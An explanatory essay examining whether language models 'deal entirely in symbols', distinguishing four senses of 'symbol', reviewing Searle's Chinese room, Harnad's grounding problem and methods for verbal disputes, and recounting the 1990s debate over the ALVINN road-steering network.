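# Do language models deal entirely in symbols? Rival definitions of "symbol" and what they imply for machine understanding

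## The claim, the argument built on it, and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and uses those patterns to produce new text. Chatbots run on language models, and many current models are multimodal, meaning they also handle images, sound or other data. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether these systems understand anything. One argument that they don't, which recurs in many forms and has no single author, is that language models deal entirely in symbols and that dealing in symbols does not amount to understanding. The strength of this argument depends on what "symbol" means, and the word has at least four meanings in the fields involved in the dispute.

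Imagine a woman and a man discussing a chatbot. She says that language models deal entirely in symbols, so they cannot understand. He answers that her complaint is out of date because the models now take images. She replies that images are symbols too, since they represent things. He suspects there is a mistake in her reply, but he cannot say what it is.

Others have published claims similar to her opening one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) quotes David Leslie, a specialist in AI ethics, who says that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" and therefore lack the basic capacity for meaning. (A vector is an ordered list of numbers, the form in which models compute.) *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes everything a model does, from training to output, as the statistical manipulation of symbols that already mean something to humans.

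Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The model handles only symbols.
2. Handling symbols is not enough for understanding.
3. So the model does not understand.

Most of the support for premise 2 comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following a program for answering messages in Chinese, a language he did not know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded that a program can make a computer appear to understand a language but cannot make it understand one.

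The sceptic's conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that no amount or arrangement of symbol handling would ever be enough for understanding. Stacking bricks does not always make a wall, since a heap is also a stack of bricks, but some walls consist only of stacked bricks. A critic could likewise grant that handling symbols does not always bring understanding and still hold that some very elaborate ways of handling them do.

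Even then the argument can fail through equivocation, the fallacy of changing a word's meaning partway through. An example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. The first premise is true if "light" means "not heavy", and the second is true if it means "pale", but no single sense makes both true. The conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers.

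The first speaker risks the same slip. To keep premise 1 true of a model that takes photographs, she uses "symbol" for anything that represents something. Searle's case for premise 2 used a much narrower meaning: marks that a person moves about by rule without knowing what they mean. If she uses the wide meaning in both premises, she has to argue that handling representations of any kind is never enough for understanding. Many scientists think that brain activity represents things, so she would also have to explain what people do beyond handling representations. If she uses the narrow meaning in both, she has to show that a model only moves marks about by rule, which is a question about how models work. Either version might succeed, but each needs its own defence, which her reply about images doesn't provide.

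### Four senses of "symbol"

- In the **broad sense**, a symbol is anything that represents or stands for something else, pictures and neural activity included. A portrait, a road map and the word "cat" all qualify.
- In the **formal sense**, a symbol is an arbitrary mark that a system handles by explicit rules, according to its shape alone, where someone can interpret the system as a whole. The digits in long division work like this for a pupil who carries the 1 without a thought for what it counts.
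- In the **conventional sense**, a symbol is a sign that convention or habit ties to its object, with no help from resemblance or physical connection. The word "cat" is one, and a photograph of a cat is not.
- In the **placeholder sense**, a symbol is an internal item that can take any value, as the *x* of algebra can. The same operation works on it whatever the value happens to be.

The broad sense of "symbol" is well established, so the first speaker can fairly call images symbols. For the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, symbolizing is the same as referring, and pictures, gestures and diagrams do it just as words do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005). Developmental psychologists also use the broad sense. According to Scientific American's *Mindful of Symbols*, pictures are the first symbolic objects that children master, though this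 takes time. When researchers put realistic colour photographs in front of nine-month-olds, every infant in the first study reached out to feel, rub, pat or scratch them, and some tried to pick the pictured objects off the page. By 18 months, children point at a picture and name what it shows.

DeLoache and Sharon (2005), in *Symbols and Similarity*, use the broad sense but count a thing as a symbol only if someone intends it to stand for something else. A child's marks are a symbol if she is trying to draw her mother, but a paint spill that happens to look similar is not. Nobody intends a pattern of neurons to stand for anything, so a definition that includes neural activity has to drop this condition, which makes it very broad. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, report an older complaint that counting everything that denotes something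 as a symbol leaves the concept "operationally vacuous".

The formal sense is stricter than the broad one because a system has to meet all eight conditions that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A portrait, for example, is a symbol only in the broad sense. But the formal sense is also looser, because a formal symbol need not stand for anything. The brackets in a logical formula serve as punctuation and are symbols only in the formal sense, so the formal sense is not just a narrower version of the broad one.

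Santoro and colleagues favour the conventional sense of "symbol", which they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce distinguished symbols from signs that work by likeness or by physical connection. A flag, for example, stands for a particular country because people agree that it does. A symbol in this sense therefore always needs an interpreter, so whether a model handles conventional symbols depends partly on whose conventions are meant, the model's or those of the people who wrote its training text.

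Programmers use "symbol" in another sense. In Lisp, a programming language popular in early AI research, a symbol is an address in computer memory that leads to a printable name and, often, to a value the program has temporarily attached to it. This is close to the placeholder sense, though the psychological version concerns variables inside a mind or a network. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, separates these computer-science symbols from the meaning-bearing symbols of philosophy and the arts, and blames the mixing of the two for "probably the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science". His example is a neural network written in Lisp. The program is full of symbols in the programmer's sense, but that doesn't show whether the network has symbols in any sense that bears on meaning.

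### Tokens, representations, syntax, semantics and grounding

A *token* is one unit of a model's input or output. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" might become six tokens, one for each word. In an image, a token can be a small piece of the picture. Calling something a token leaves open whether it is a symbol, and in which sense.

A *representation* is a state that carries content about something and can therefore be right or wrong about it. A fuel gauge that shows "full" when the tank is empty is wrong about the tank. It also matters for whom a thing is a representation. A photograph of a cat represents a cat to the person who sends it to a chatbot, but the first speaker's remark that images "represent things" does not settle whether anything inside the model represents the cat.

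*Syntax* is the form of signs and the rules for combining them; *semantics* is what the signs mean. Someone who had learned to tell well-formed Hungarian sentences from ill-formed ones by their word order and word endings, but had no idea what any of them meant, would know some of the syntax of Hungarian and none of the semantics.

*Grounding* is whatever connects a sign or an internal state to the thing it is about. Steels gives the example of the word "ball", which is grounded for someone who can tell by sight or touch whether an object is a ball, and so can use the word for the right things. He adds that many words, such as "serendipity", will never be grounded in perception this directly. Requiring a model to ground every word in its senses would therefore hold it to a standard that people can't meet.

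### Three things people mean by "understanding"

*Understanding Large Language Models* points out that "understanding" has no agreed definition either. Much of the argument depends on which of three meanings a speaker has in mind.

Many people use "understanding" to mean competent use. On this view, someone understands a language if they can answer questions in it, follow instructions and draw the right inferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such an inference. If a colleague is praised only for always being on time, a competent listener gathers that the speaker may have nothing better to say. Language models interpret many hints of this sort correctly. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) accepts that models have this skill but contends that current models use language without understanding it. Two people could agree on every observation of a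 model's behaviour and still disagree about that claim.

Others mean a grasp of what words refer to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that when someone asserts that Paris is the capital of France, the truth of her claim depends on facts about a city and a state, whereas a model processes only the string "Paris" and never connects it to the place. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) also denies that models grasp the meaning of their own fluent dialogues, and finds this unsurprising because models only read text in training. That reason applies to text-only models but not to those that also learn from images, so the second speaker's reply about images is a strong objection here. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* disputes the assumption both papers share. It accepts that Searle's charge of "syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the AI of 1980,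 but argues that today's language models do have a way of connecting words to meaning.

A third group uses "understanding" to mean the conscious experience of meaning, such as how it feels when a sentence in one's own language makes sense and a string of foreign sounds does not. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, separates this sense from the others. He argues that models think and understand, but says at the outset that he will not claim they have first-person experience. He also holds that human understanding mostly does not depend on consciousness.

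The meaning of premise 2 depends on which of these senses of "understanding" it uses. Searle describes a room whose answers are good enough to convince the people outside that it contains a Chinese speaker. If understanding is competent use, the room as a whole understands Chinese, and the thought experiment is a counterexample to premise 2. Searle's argument therefore works only if understanding means reference or experience. Its conclusion is then limited to those senses, so showing that a model has no experience of meaning would not establish that it will misread a contract.

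### Restating the claim without the word

With two such slippery words in one short argument, people can easily quarrel about language while believing that they are quarrelling about machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. Because people are often unable to define their own terms, he offers a test that does not rely on definitions, the method of elimination:

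1. Bar the disputed term, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had some substance, and the parties can get on with arguing about that. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal.

Some disagreements are only about a word, and others remain when the word is dropped. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet", whereas a dispute over whether a man is a murderer can continue as a dispute over whether he used the knife.

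Chalmers allows one exception. If a language's only moral term were "good", barring that term would leave its speakers unable to state a moral disagreement, even though the disagreement might be real. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare and confined to words for especially basic concepts.

In *Taboo Your Words*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) recommends much the same exercise and names it after a party game in which players convey a word without saying it. His example is a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. When they may not use the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says nobody has an experience of hearing. Each can accept what the other has said. Yudkowsky contrasts this with two men who disagree about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. Rewording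 does not settle their disagreement, because they expect to see different things.

The two versions differ in technique. Chalmers accepts replacing a disputed word with numbered variants, each with a stipulated meaning, and then asking whether the parties disagree about any of them. The four senses of "symbol" suit this method. Yudkowsky warns against substituting a new word that serves the same purpose as the old one, and asks for a description of outward observations and inner mechanisms. His warning is sound for "symbol in the formal sense", which can become a slogan as easily as "symbol" did. Anyone who uses the label should be able to say which marks they mean, what the rules for moving them are, and what in the machine makes those rules explicit.

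In the two speakers' dispute, the test separates three claims that her sentence combined. Without the word "symbol", she might say that everything people give the model stands for something. He can agree, which settles their quarrel about images. She might say instead that the model only moves arbitrary marks around by explicit rules that depend only on their shape. He can deny that, and evidence about the inside of the model bears on who is right. Or she might say that nothing connects the model's internal states to cats or to Paris. This is a claim about grounding, and it could be true or false whatever anyone calls the inputs.

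Barring "understand" as well is harder, and there are reasons to doubt that it would dissolve the whole dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disagreements over these systems to deep-seated disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more careful wording does not remove. Words can also matter in their own right. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", where a community's decision to apply the term may change how people treat an act. Applying "understands" to a machine may similarly change how far people trust it. Experience could also be one of Chalmers's exceptions. A speaker who says that the model has no felt sense of meaning may be unable to make the point without "felt", "experience" or a near synonym, and that would not prove that she and her opponent agree.

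## The Chinese room: symbols as shapes handled by rule

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some supporters of this work held that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called that view "strong AI" and argued against it. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

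Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match marks in one batch with marks in another, and which marks to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the marks he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English stories and sees the Chinese writing as squiggles.

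By "formal", Searle means only that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. Since a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding anything, he concludes that no such rules are sufficient for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he restated the argument in 1984 with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
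3. Form by itself does not amount to content and is not enough to produce it.

He concluded from these premises that no program is enough by itself for a mind. He used the room to support the third premise. The belief that it is raining, an example from the 1980 paper, illustrates the second. Its content makes it the belief that it is raining. The belief has no particular shape, since speakers of different languages can express it in different sentences.

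"Symbol" has its formal sense throughout this argument. Searle says of a computer's formal operations that "they aren't even symbol manipulations, since the symbols don't symbolize anything". He thinks any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read its output.

Searle concludes only that running a program is not enough for understanding. He accepts that a machine could think, because he regards human beings as machines that think. He thinks that brains produce understanding through their particular physical powers, and he leaves open whether some other material could have the same powers. Anyone who uses his argument against a language model must therefore also claim that the model has nothing relevant beyond its program.

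### Eight conditions for a symbol system

A computer program involves more than identifying marks by shape. Harnad, who accepted the core of Searle's argument, drew a fuller definition of a symbol system from the work of the founders of computing and later theorists of mind. Chess can illustrate this definition. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess-playing "paper machine", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the forerunners of the Chinese room. The machine is a set of written instructions that a person can carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess or even that it exists. The person receives and returns slips of paper with strings such as "N-KB3", which in an older chess notation means that a knight moves to a particular square.

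The eight conditions, applied to this operator and her slips, are:

1. The system has a set of arbitrary physical marks. "N" stands for the knight, but any other mark would do as well, and German players write "S".
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the marks. A rule might read: "If the first slip is P-K4, write P-K4 on a new slip."
3. The rules are themselves marks and strings of marks. The operator could copy out or amend an instruction just as she could a move.
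4. The rules depend only on the shapes of the marks. She has to tell an "N" from a "B", but not to know that they stand for different pieces.
5. The work consists of combining and recombining marks by rule. She puts letters, numerals and a hyphen together in permitted orders, and the same few marks serve for every move.
6. Some marks are atomic, meaning that the rules never divide them. "N", "B" and "3" are examples.
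7. Other items are composite strings of atomic marks. "N-KB3" is one, and the record of a game is a longer one.
8. Someone can interpret the whole system and all its parts systematically. If "N" means the knight and "KB3" a certain square, then "N-KB3" means a move and the record describes a game. The interpretation has to work for every string that the rules could produce, including those that nobody has yet written.

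The man in Searle's room meets all eight conditions. Harnad insists on the full set because many things meet a few of them. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees and off above 70", but that rule is not written anywhere inside it. No part of the thermostat corresponds to "furnace" or "below", and nobody could recombine its parts to make a different rule. Harnad takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the distinction between following a rule, as the chess operator does, and merely behaving in accordance with one, as the thermostat does.

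Almost anything that behaves regularly fits some rule, so under a weaker definition almost anything could count as symbolic. Harnad warns that "symbolic" would then be an "unexplicated metaphor" that probably differs from speaker to speaker. Whether a language model meets the eight conditions depends on what happens inside it, and regular output does not settle that.

### The dictionary and the grounding problem

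A system meets the eighth condition if an outsider can interpret it, even if the marks mean nothing to the system itself. Harnad illustrates this with a Chinese dictionary whose definitions are also in Chinese. An English speaker trying to learn Chinese from this book alone looks up the word for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". She can't read those either, so she looks them up and finds more characters, and she could continue forever without learning what any of them means. Harnad calls her task difficult but does not rule it out, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions. He thinks they do this by relying on a first language and their experience of the world.

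In the second version, the learner has no first language and has to learn Chinese from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, even with every other text ever written in Chinese. He thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position. He gave the name *symbol grounding problem* to the question of how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, instead of meanings borrowed from the people who interpret them. The words in a printed book mean something only because of what is in people's heads. The meanings in people's heads cannot all be borrowed in this way, so Harnad concludes that thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone.

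One reply is that symbols get their meanings from being connected to the world "in the right way", but Harnad answers that working out the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining how minds work. A learner who could already pick out whatever each definition describes would hardly need the dictionary. His example does not prove that the second learner must fail, though, and researchers now use experiments to study how much a system can learn about the world from text alone.

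The dictionary example also supports a different claim from the Chinese room. It shows that the learner lacks any link between the characters and zebras, which is a problem of reference. Searle's claim is about understanding, and he denies that adding such links would produce it.

### The systems reply

A common objection to the Chinese room is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. People who think that computers understand do not usually mean that the processor understands by itself.

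Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some critics reply that part of him understands Chinese while the rest does not. Searle responds that the part that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

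According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole argues that even if Searle memorised the rules and still didn't understand Chinese, this would not show that there was no understanding. Suppose people asked the room, in Chinese, how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle.

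Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, finds this far-fetched because it would mean that memorising many meaningless symbols could create a second mind in the same head, without the first mind being aware of it. He admits that the Chinese room is not a proof, but calls its conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know. Searle's critics have not explained how the system comes to understand anything, and Searle has not shown that a system he is part of could understand only if he did.

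### The robot reply and the camera

Another objection is that a computer inside a robot could understand Chinese, even though one shut in a room could not. The robot would have a television camera, arms and legs, and could walk about, hammer nails and eat. It could encounter hamburgers as well as the word for them, which seems to be what the man in the room was missing.

Searle first points out that this objection concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself in the room inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors in its limbs. He still just matches symbols with symbols according to the rules. He does not see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm.

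In this reply, Searle anticipated the present dispute over images. Like the first speaker in the earlier dialogue, he counted camera input as symbols, but he meant "symbol" in the formal sense rather than her broad one. The man in the robot does not know that any of his symbols represent anything, and they count as symbols because he recognises them by shape and moves them by rule. She can use Searle's answer only if a photograph reaches a model as arbitrary marks, the way camera input reaches the man, and that depends on how the model encodes images.

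Searle stipulated that camera input takes this form; he did not argue that it has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version, in which the camera's output reaches the man as binary digits on a paper tape. These digits are less arbitrary than Chinese words. If he copied the digits of an uncompressed picture onto graph paper, in rows of the right length, and shaded a square for every 1, he might see a hamburger. He could not produce such a picture by shading squares according to the Chinese word for "hamburger". A man who never draws the picture learns nothing from this, so Searle's conclusion about him still holds. But the example shows that a string of digits can preserve something of the scene it came from.

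The philosopher Jerry Fodor, according to the same entry, raised a different objection. He argued that Searle has shown at most that a little man passing symbols around is the wrong kind of link between a computer and the world, which doesn't mean that every kind of link would fail. Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, argued that the Chinese room does not threaten models that do some of their work without symbols. In the robot, for instance, a camera turns light into electrical signals before the man takes over.

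Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, called Harnad's appeal to sensors ad hoc because it did not come from any study of how brains produce thought. Harnad responded, in a reply published with it, that a robot whose symbols are causally connected to the things they stand for has more than syntax. He could not say whether this was enough for the kind of meaning that conscious thoughts have. The robot reply is therefore stronger if understanding means grasping what words refer to than if it means consciously experiencing their meaning.

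### From "formal" to "no understanding"

Calling a process formal tells us which features of the marks its rules use, but the marks may also have other features, such as meaning. A librarian can shelve books by the numbers on their spines and ignore what the books are about, but the books are still about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey argues that the items a computer program handles by their form can also have meanings, even though the program doesn't use those meanings to specify them.

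Searle would reply that library books have only borrowed meanings. That may be right, but it is a further claim about where meaning comes from, and it does not follow from the definition of "formal". Some philosophers hold that an internal state means "kiwi" if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. Others hold that its meaning comes from its connections to other internal states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". On either theory, a computer that follows purely formal rules could have states with meanings of their own. Searle rejects these theories, so his argument gives their supporters little reason to abandon them.

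A running program is also more than syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This overlooks what happens when someone carries out the recipe. A computer running a program is likewise a physical system whose parts affect one another and sometimes the outside world.

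Harnad reconstructs the argument in a form that avoids this problem. Its target is computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states and that the physical details of the machine do not matter so long as it runs the right program. If the theory is true, anything that runs the right program for Chinese understands Chinese. Searle could run the program but would not understand Chinese, so the theory is false.

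A defender of computationalism could say that the electronic hardware matters, but Harnad thinks this abandons computationalism. The defender could also deny that Searle's report settles whether there is any understanding. Harnad concedes that the argument depends on treating understanding as a conscious state, since Searle can report only what he is aware of. He concludes that running a program may be part of understanding but cannot be all of it.

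The thought experiment makes a strong case that the man can carry out a program perfectly without understanding any of the language it processes, just as Turing's operator can produce good moves without knowing that chess exists. Most critics accept this, although a few suggest he might understand Chinese without realising it. Whether the whole system understands Chinese remains an open question.

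### Does the argument need a fixed rulebook?

Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room persuades people largely because of how they picture it. The trolley problem is just as hard if the trolley is a self-driving car, but the Chinese room, in Kim's view, depends on two details. One is that someone else wrote the rulebook in advance and it never changes, so "mountain" and "river" are related only as the rules state. The other is that the man in the room cannot tell whether a question is about emotions or geography.

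Kim says that these details described the AI of 1980 reasonably well but do not fit systems that learn. He cites an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network learned a method that nobody had programmed into it, based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves. His evidence on the second detail is more mixed. When an Anthropic researcher artificially activated a concept inside language models and asked them what they noticed, the best model identified it about 20% of the time. A separate study of 21 open models found no sign that they had special access to their own knowledge of language. Kim concludes that applying the argument to current models takes further support, but not that these models understand or that Searle was wrong.

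Kim also proposes replacing the yes-or-no question about understanding with three others: how well a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. He places the Chinese room near zero on the first two and high on the third, because the man is conscious. The first and third placements are doubtful. A rulebook whose answers pass for a native speaker's would have to contain some record of how mountains and rivers are related, and even Schank's programs stored organised information about restaurants. The consciousness belongs to the man, and according to the systems reply, what is true of the man need not be true of the whole system.

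Searle had considered machines that do not work from a rulebook of Kim's kind. He argued in 1993 that if a particular neural network is defined only by the computation it performs, then a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can perform the same computation, and so can a man following rules. Suppose the man has a book of the numbers that a network learned in training, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. He could work out the network's answers in Chinese, very slowly, and still understand no Chinese. The instructions could also tell him to change some of the numbers as he went, so the argument does not require a fixed book.

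This defends Searle's claim about the man but does not support a claim about the system. Searle's water-pipe example has the same weakness. He imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of pipes laid out like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this verdict no longer rests only on what the man fails to understand. It also relies on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand anything, and Kim is right that such an intuition may depend on how the system is pictured.

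The man with the book of numbers also handles numerals instead of the Chinese characters used in the original room. He can still recognise the numerals by shape, but no single numeral has to mean "mountain" or "river", whereas each Chinese character meant something to the people outside. The network's arithmetic can therefore be symbolic in the formal sense even if the network contains no explicit rules about words.

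## ALVINN: a 1990s dispute over a network that steered by camera

In the early 1990s, researchers argued over whether a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) handled symbols. ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It turned camera pictures of the road into steering directions and used no words. One of the critics had built it, and the two sides disagreed more about what "symbol" should mean than about how the network worked.

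### How ALVINN steered

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version of the network, which he presented at a conference in 1988. It had 1,217 input units, each holding one number. A 30-by-32 grid of 960 units covered the picture from a video camera. Each unit's number was proportional to the brightness of the blue light in one patch of the picture, because blue gave the sharpest contrast between the road and everything else. A laser range finder supplied another 256 numbers, which were higher where obstacles were closer. The last input unit recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture.

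Every input unit fed into each of 29 hidden units, which lay between the input and the output. A hidden unit multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and passed on a number that depended on the total. The hidden units fed 46 output units in the same way. One output unit indicated whether the road was currently lighter or darker than its surroundings. The other 45 represented steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right, and the van took the direction whose unit had the highest number.

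Pomerleau set the network's weights by training it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. He used backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial pictures. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, at half a metre per second.

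Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* later described a smaller version that learned from a human driver. It had the same 960 camera inputs but only 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, for a total of 4,950 connections. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network trained on the camera's pictures and the driver's steering. Since a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the network could not learn from these pictures how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each picture to make 14 more, as if the van stood in slightly different positions, and corrected the steering direction to match. After training, the network could process 25 pictures a second and drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

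Nobody programmed either version to detect roads. Pomerleau examined the hidden units' weights to find out what they responded to. When all the roads in the first version's training pictures had the same width, a typical hidden unit responded to between one and three whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the later version learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side.

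### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The dispute concerned an idea that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger structures, called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

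They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They did not claim that every symbol system is already intelligent.

Their symbols, unlike the meaningless marks of formal logic, can designate things. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a computer can use a file's name to open, change or delete the file. Designation in this sense requires only a working connection between the expression and the object, not a conscious grasp of meaning.

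The sceptic argues that handling symbols keeps a machine from understanding, whereas Newell and Simon held that it makes intelligence possible. The two positions are compatible if the sceptic means that the machine has no experience of meaning, because Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about intelligent action. They conflict if the sceptic means that a symbol-handling machine can never use language competently.

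### Vera and Simon's wider definition

By the early 1990s, some researchers argued that people and animals mostly act by responding directly to their surroundings, with little use of symbols, plans or internal models. This approach was known as situated action. Alonso Vera and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that the systems the approach's supporters admired were full of symbols. They wrote, "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote."

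For Vera and Simon, a pattern is something a system can compare with another pattern, judge to be the same or different, and respond to accordingly. Seeing a cat might create the pattern CAT in a system's memory. This pattern designates the animal, and the system may have a separate one for the word "cat". The system can be mistaken, because CAT may appear when no cat is there. Perception and movement connect these patterns to the world and give them meaning. Vera and Simon's symbols are therefore grounded from the start, unlike those of the man in Searle's Chinese room.

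Vera and Simon defined symbols broadly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built mobile robots that avoided obstacles without any central model of their surroundings. One part of such a robot converted sonar readings into a map of distances, and another stopped the robot if something lay directly ahead. Vera and Simon called these robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They also held that a neuron's activation can be a symbol as readily as a tiny magnetic field in a computer can, and that DNA represents information symbolically.

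Vera and Simon also rejected the idea that symbols must be placeholders. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written a program, Pengi, that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi kept track of "the bee that is chasing me", whichever bee that was. Agre and Chapman said it did not use symbols in the traditional sense, because it had no variables attached to particular bees. Vera and Simon answered that, by this reasoning, ordinary expressions such as "that block" and "she" would not be symbols either.

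Vera and Simon also used the van as an example. As a whole it clearly used symbols even in a stricter sense, since its route-planning software worked from an internal map. The steering network could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. Pomerleau made the same distinction when he called a planned map module for ALVINN "symbolic" and the networks "connectionist", the term for systems built from many simple connected units. The disagreement was over whether the network on its own was symbolic. Vera and Simon said in a footnote that they believed it was, but they did not argue the point there. Their definition does supply an argument, since a pattern in the hidden units can designate the edge of a road and a pattern in the output units can designate a turn.

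### Signals and symbols

In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994), Touretzky and Pomerleau objected that Vera and Simon were forcing ALVINN "into their already bulging symbolist tent" and had stretched the physical symbol system hypothesis too far. Their objection depends on a distinction between signals and symbols.

A signal is a physical quantity that varies with something and so carries information about it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a signal, because slightly warmer air makes the column slightly taller. The written numeral "21" can give the same temperature, but its shape does not vary with the air's warmth in this way, and swapping its two digits gives a much lower temperature with the same marks. Both the column and the numeral are symbols in the broad sense, but only the numeral is a symbol on a narrower definition.

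If every signal is a symbol, both halves of Newell and Simon's hypothesis become nearly empty. Sufficiency is easy to grant, because physical symbol systems can carry out any computation and so can in principle simulate any process that a computer can describe in digits. Touretzky and Pomerleau said that only "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would then deny that such a system could be intelligent. Necessity is just as easy to grant, because every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals, and so none could be a counterexample.

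This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon presented it as an empirical claim that could be false. They said it went far beyond the general argument that a universal computer can carry out any computation, because it also described how an intelligent system must be organised. A wider definition of "symbol" makes the hypothesis less informative about that organisation.

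The 1975 lecture itself contains requirements that would keep the hypothesis informative. As well as designating things, a physical symbol system must meet conditions such as these:

- Any symbol can designate any expression. Nothing about the symbol fixes in advance what it stands for.
- Some expressions designate the machine's own processes, and the machine can carry out a process when given its expression.
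- Expressions last until the system changes or deletes them.
- The system can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

ALVINN's network meets the condition of designation on this list, since its behaviour depends on the road, but it lacks most of the flexibility that Newell and Simon asked for. An input unit for the top left of the picture always responds to the top left, and a brighter patch always gives it a higher number. Nobody could make it stand for something else without rewiring the network. In the output row, neighbouring units stand for neighbouring directions. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activation across nine of these units, highest at the correct direction and lower on either side. Each new picture also replaces the numbers from the last one, and the network has a fixed number of units to hold them. Harnad's eight conditions exclude the network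 too, because it has no explicit rules about roads.

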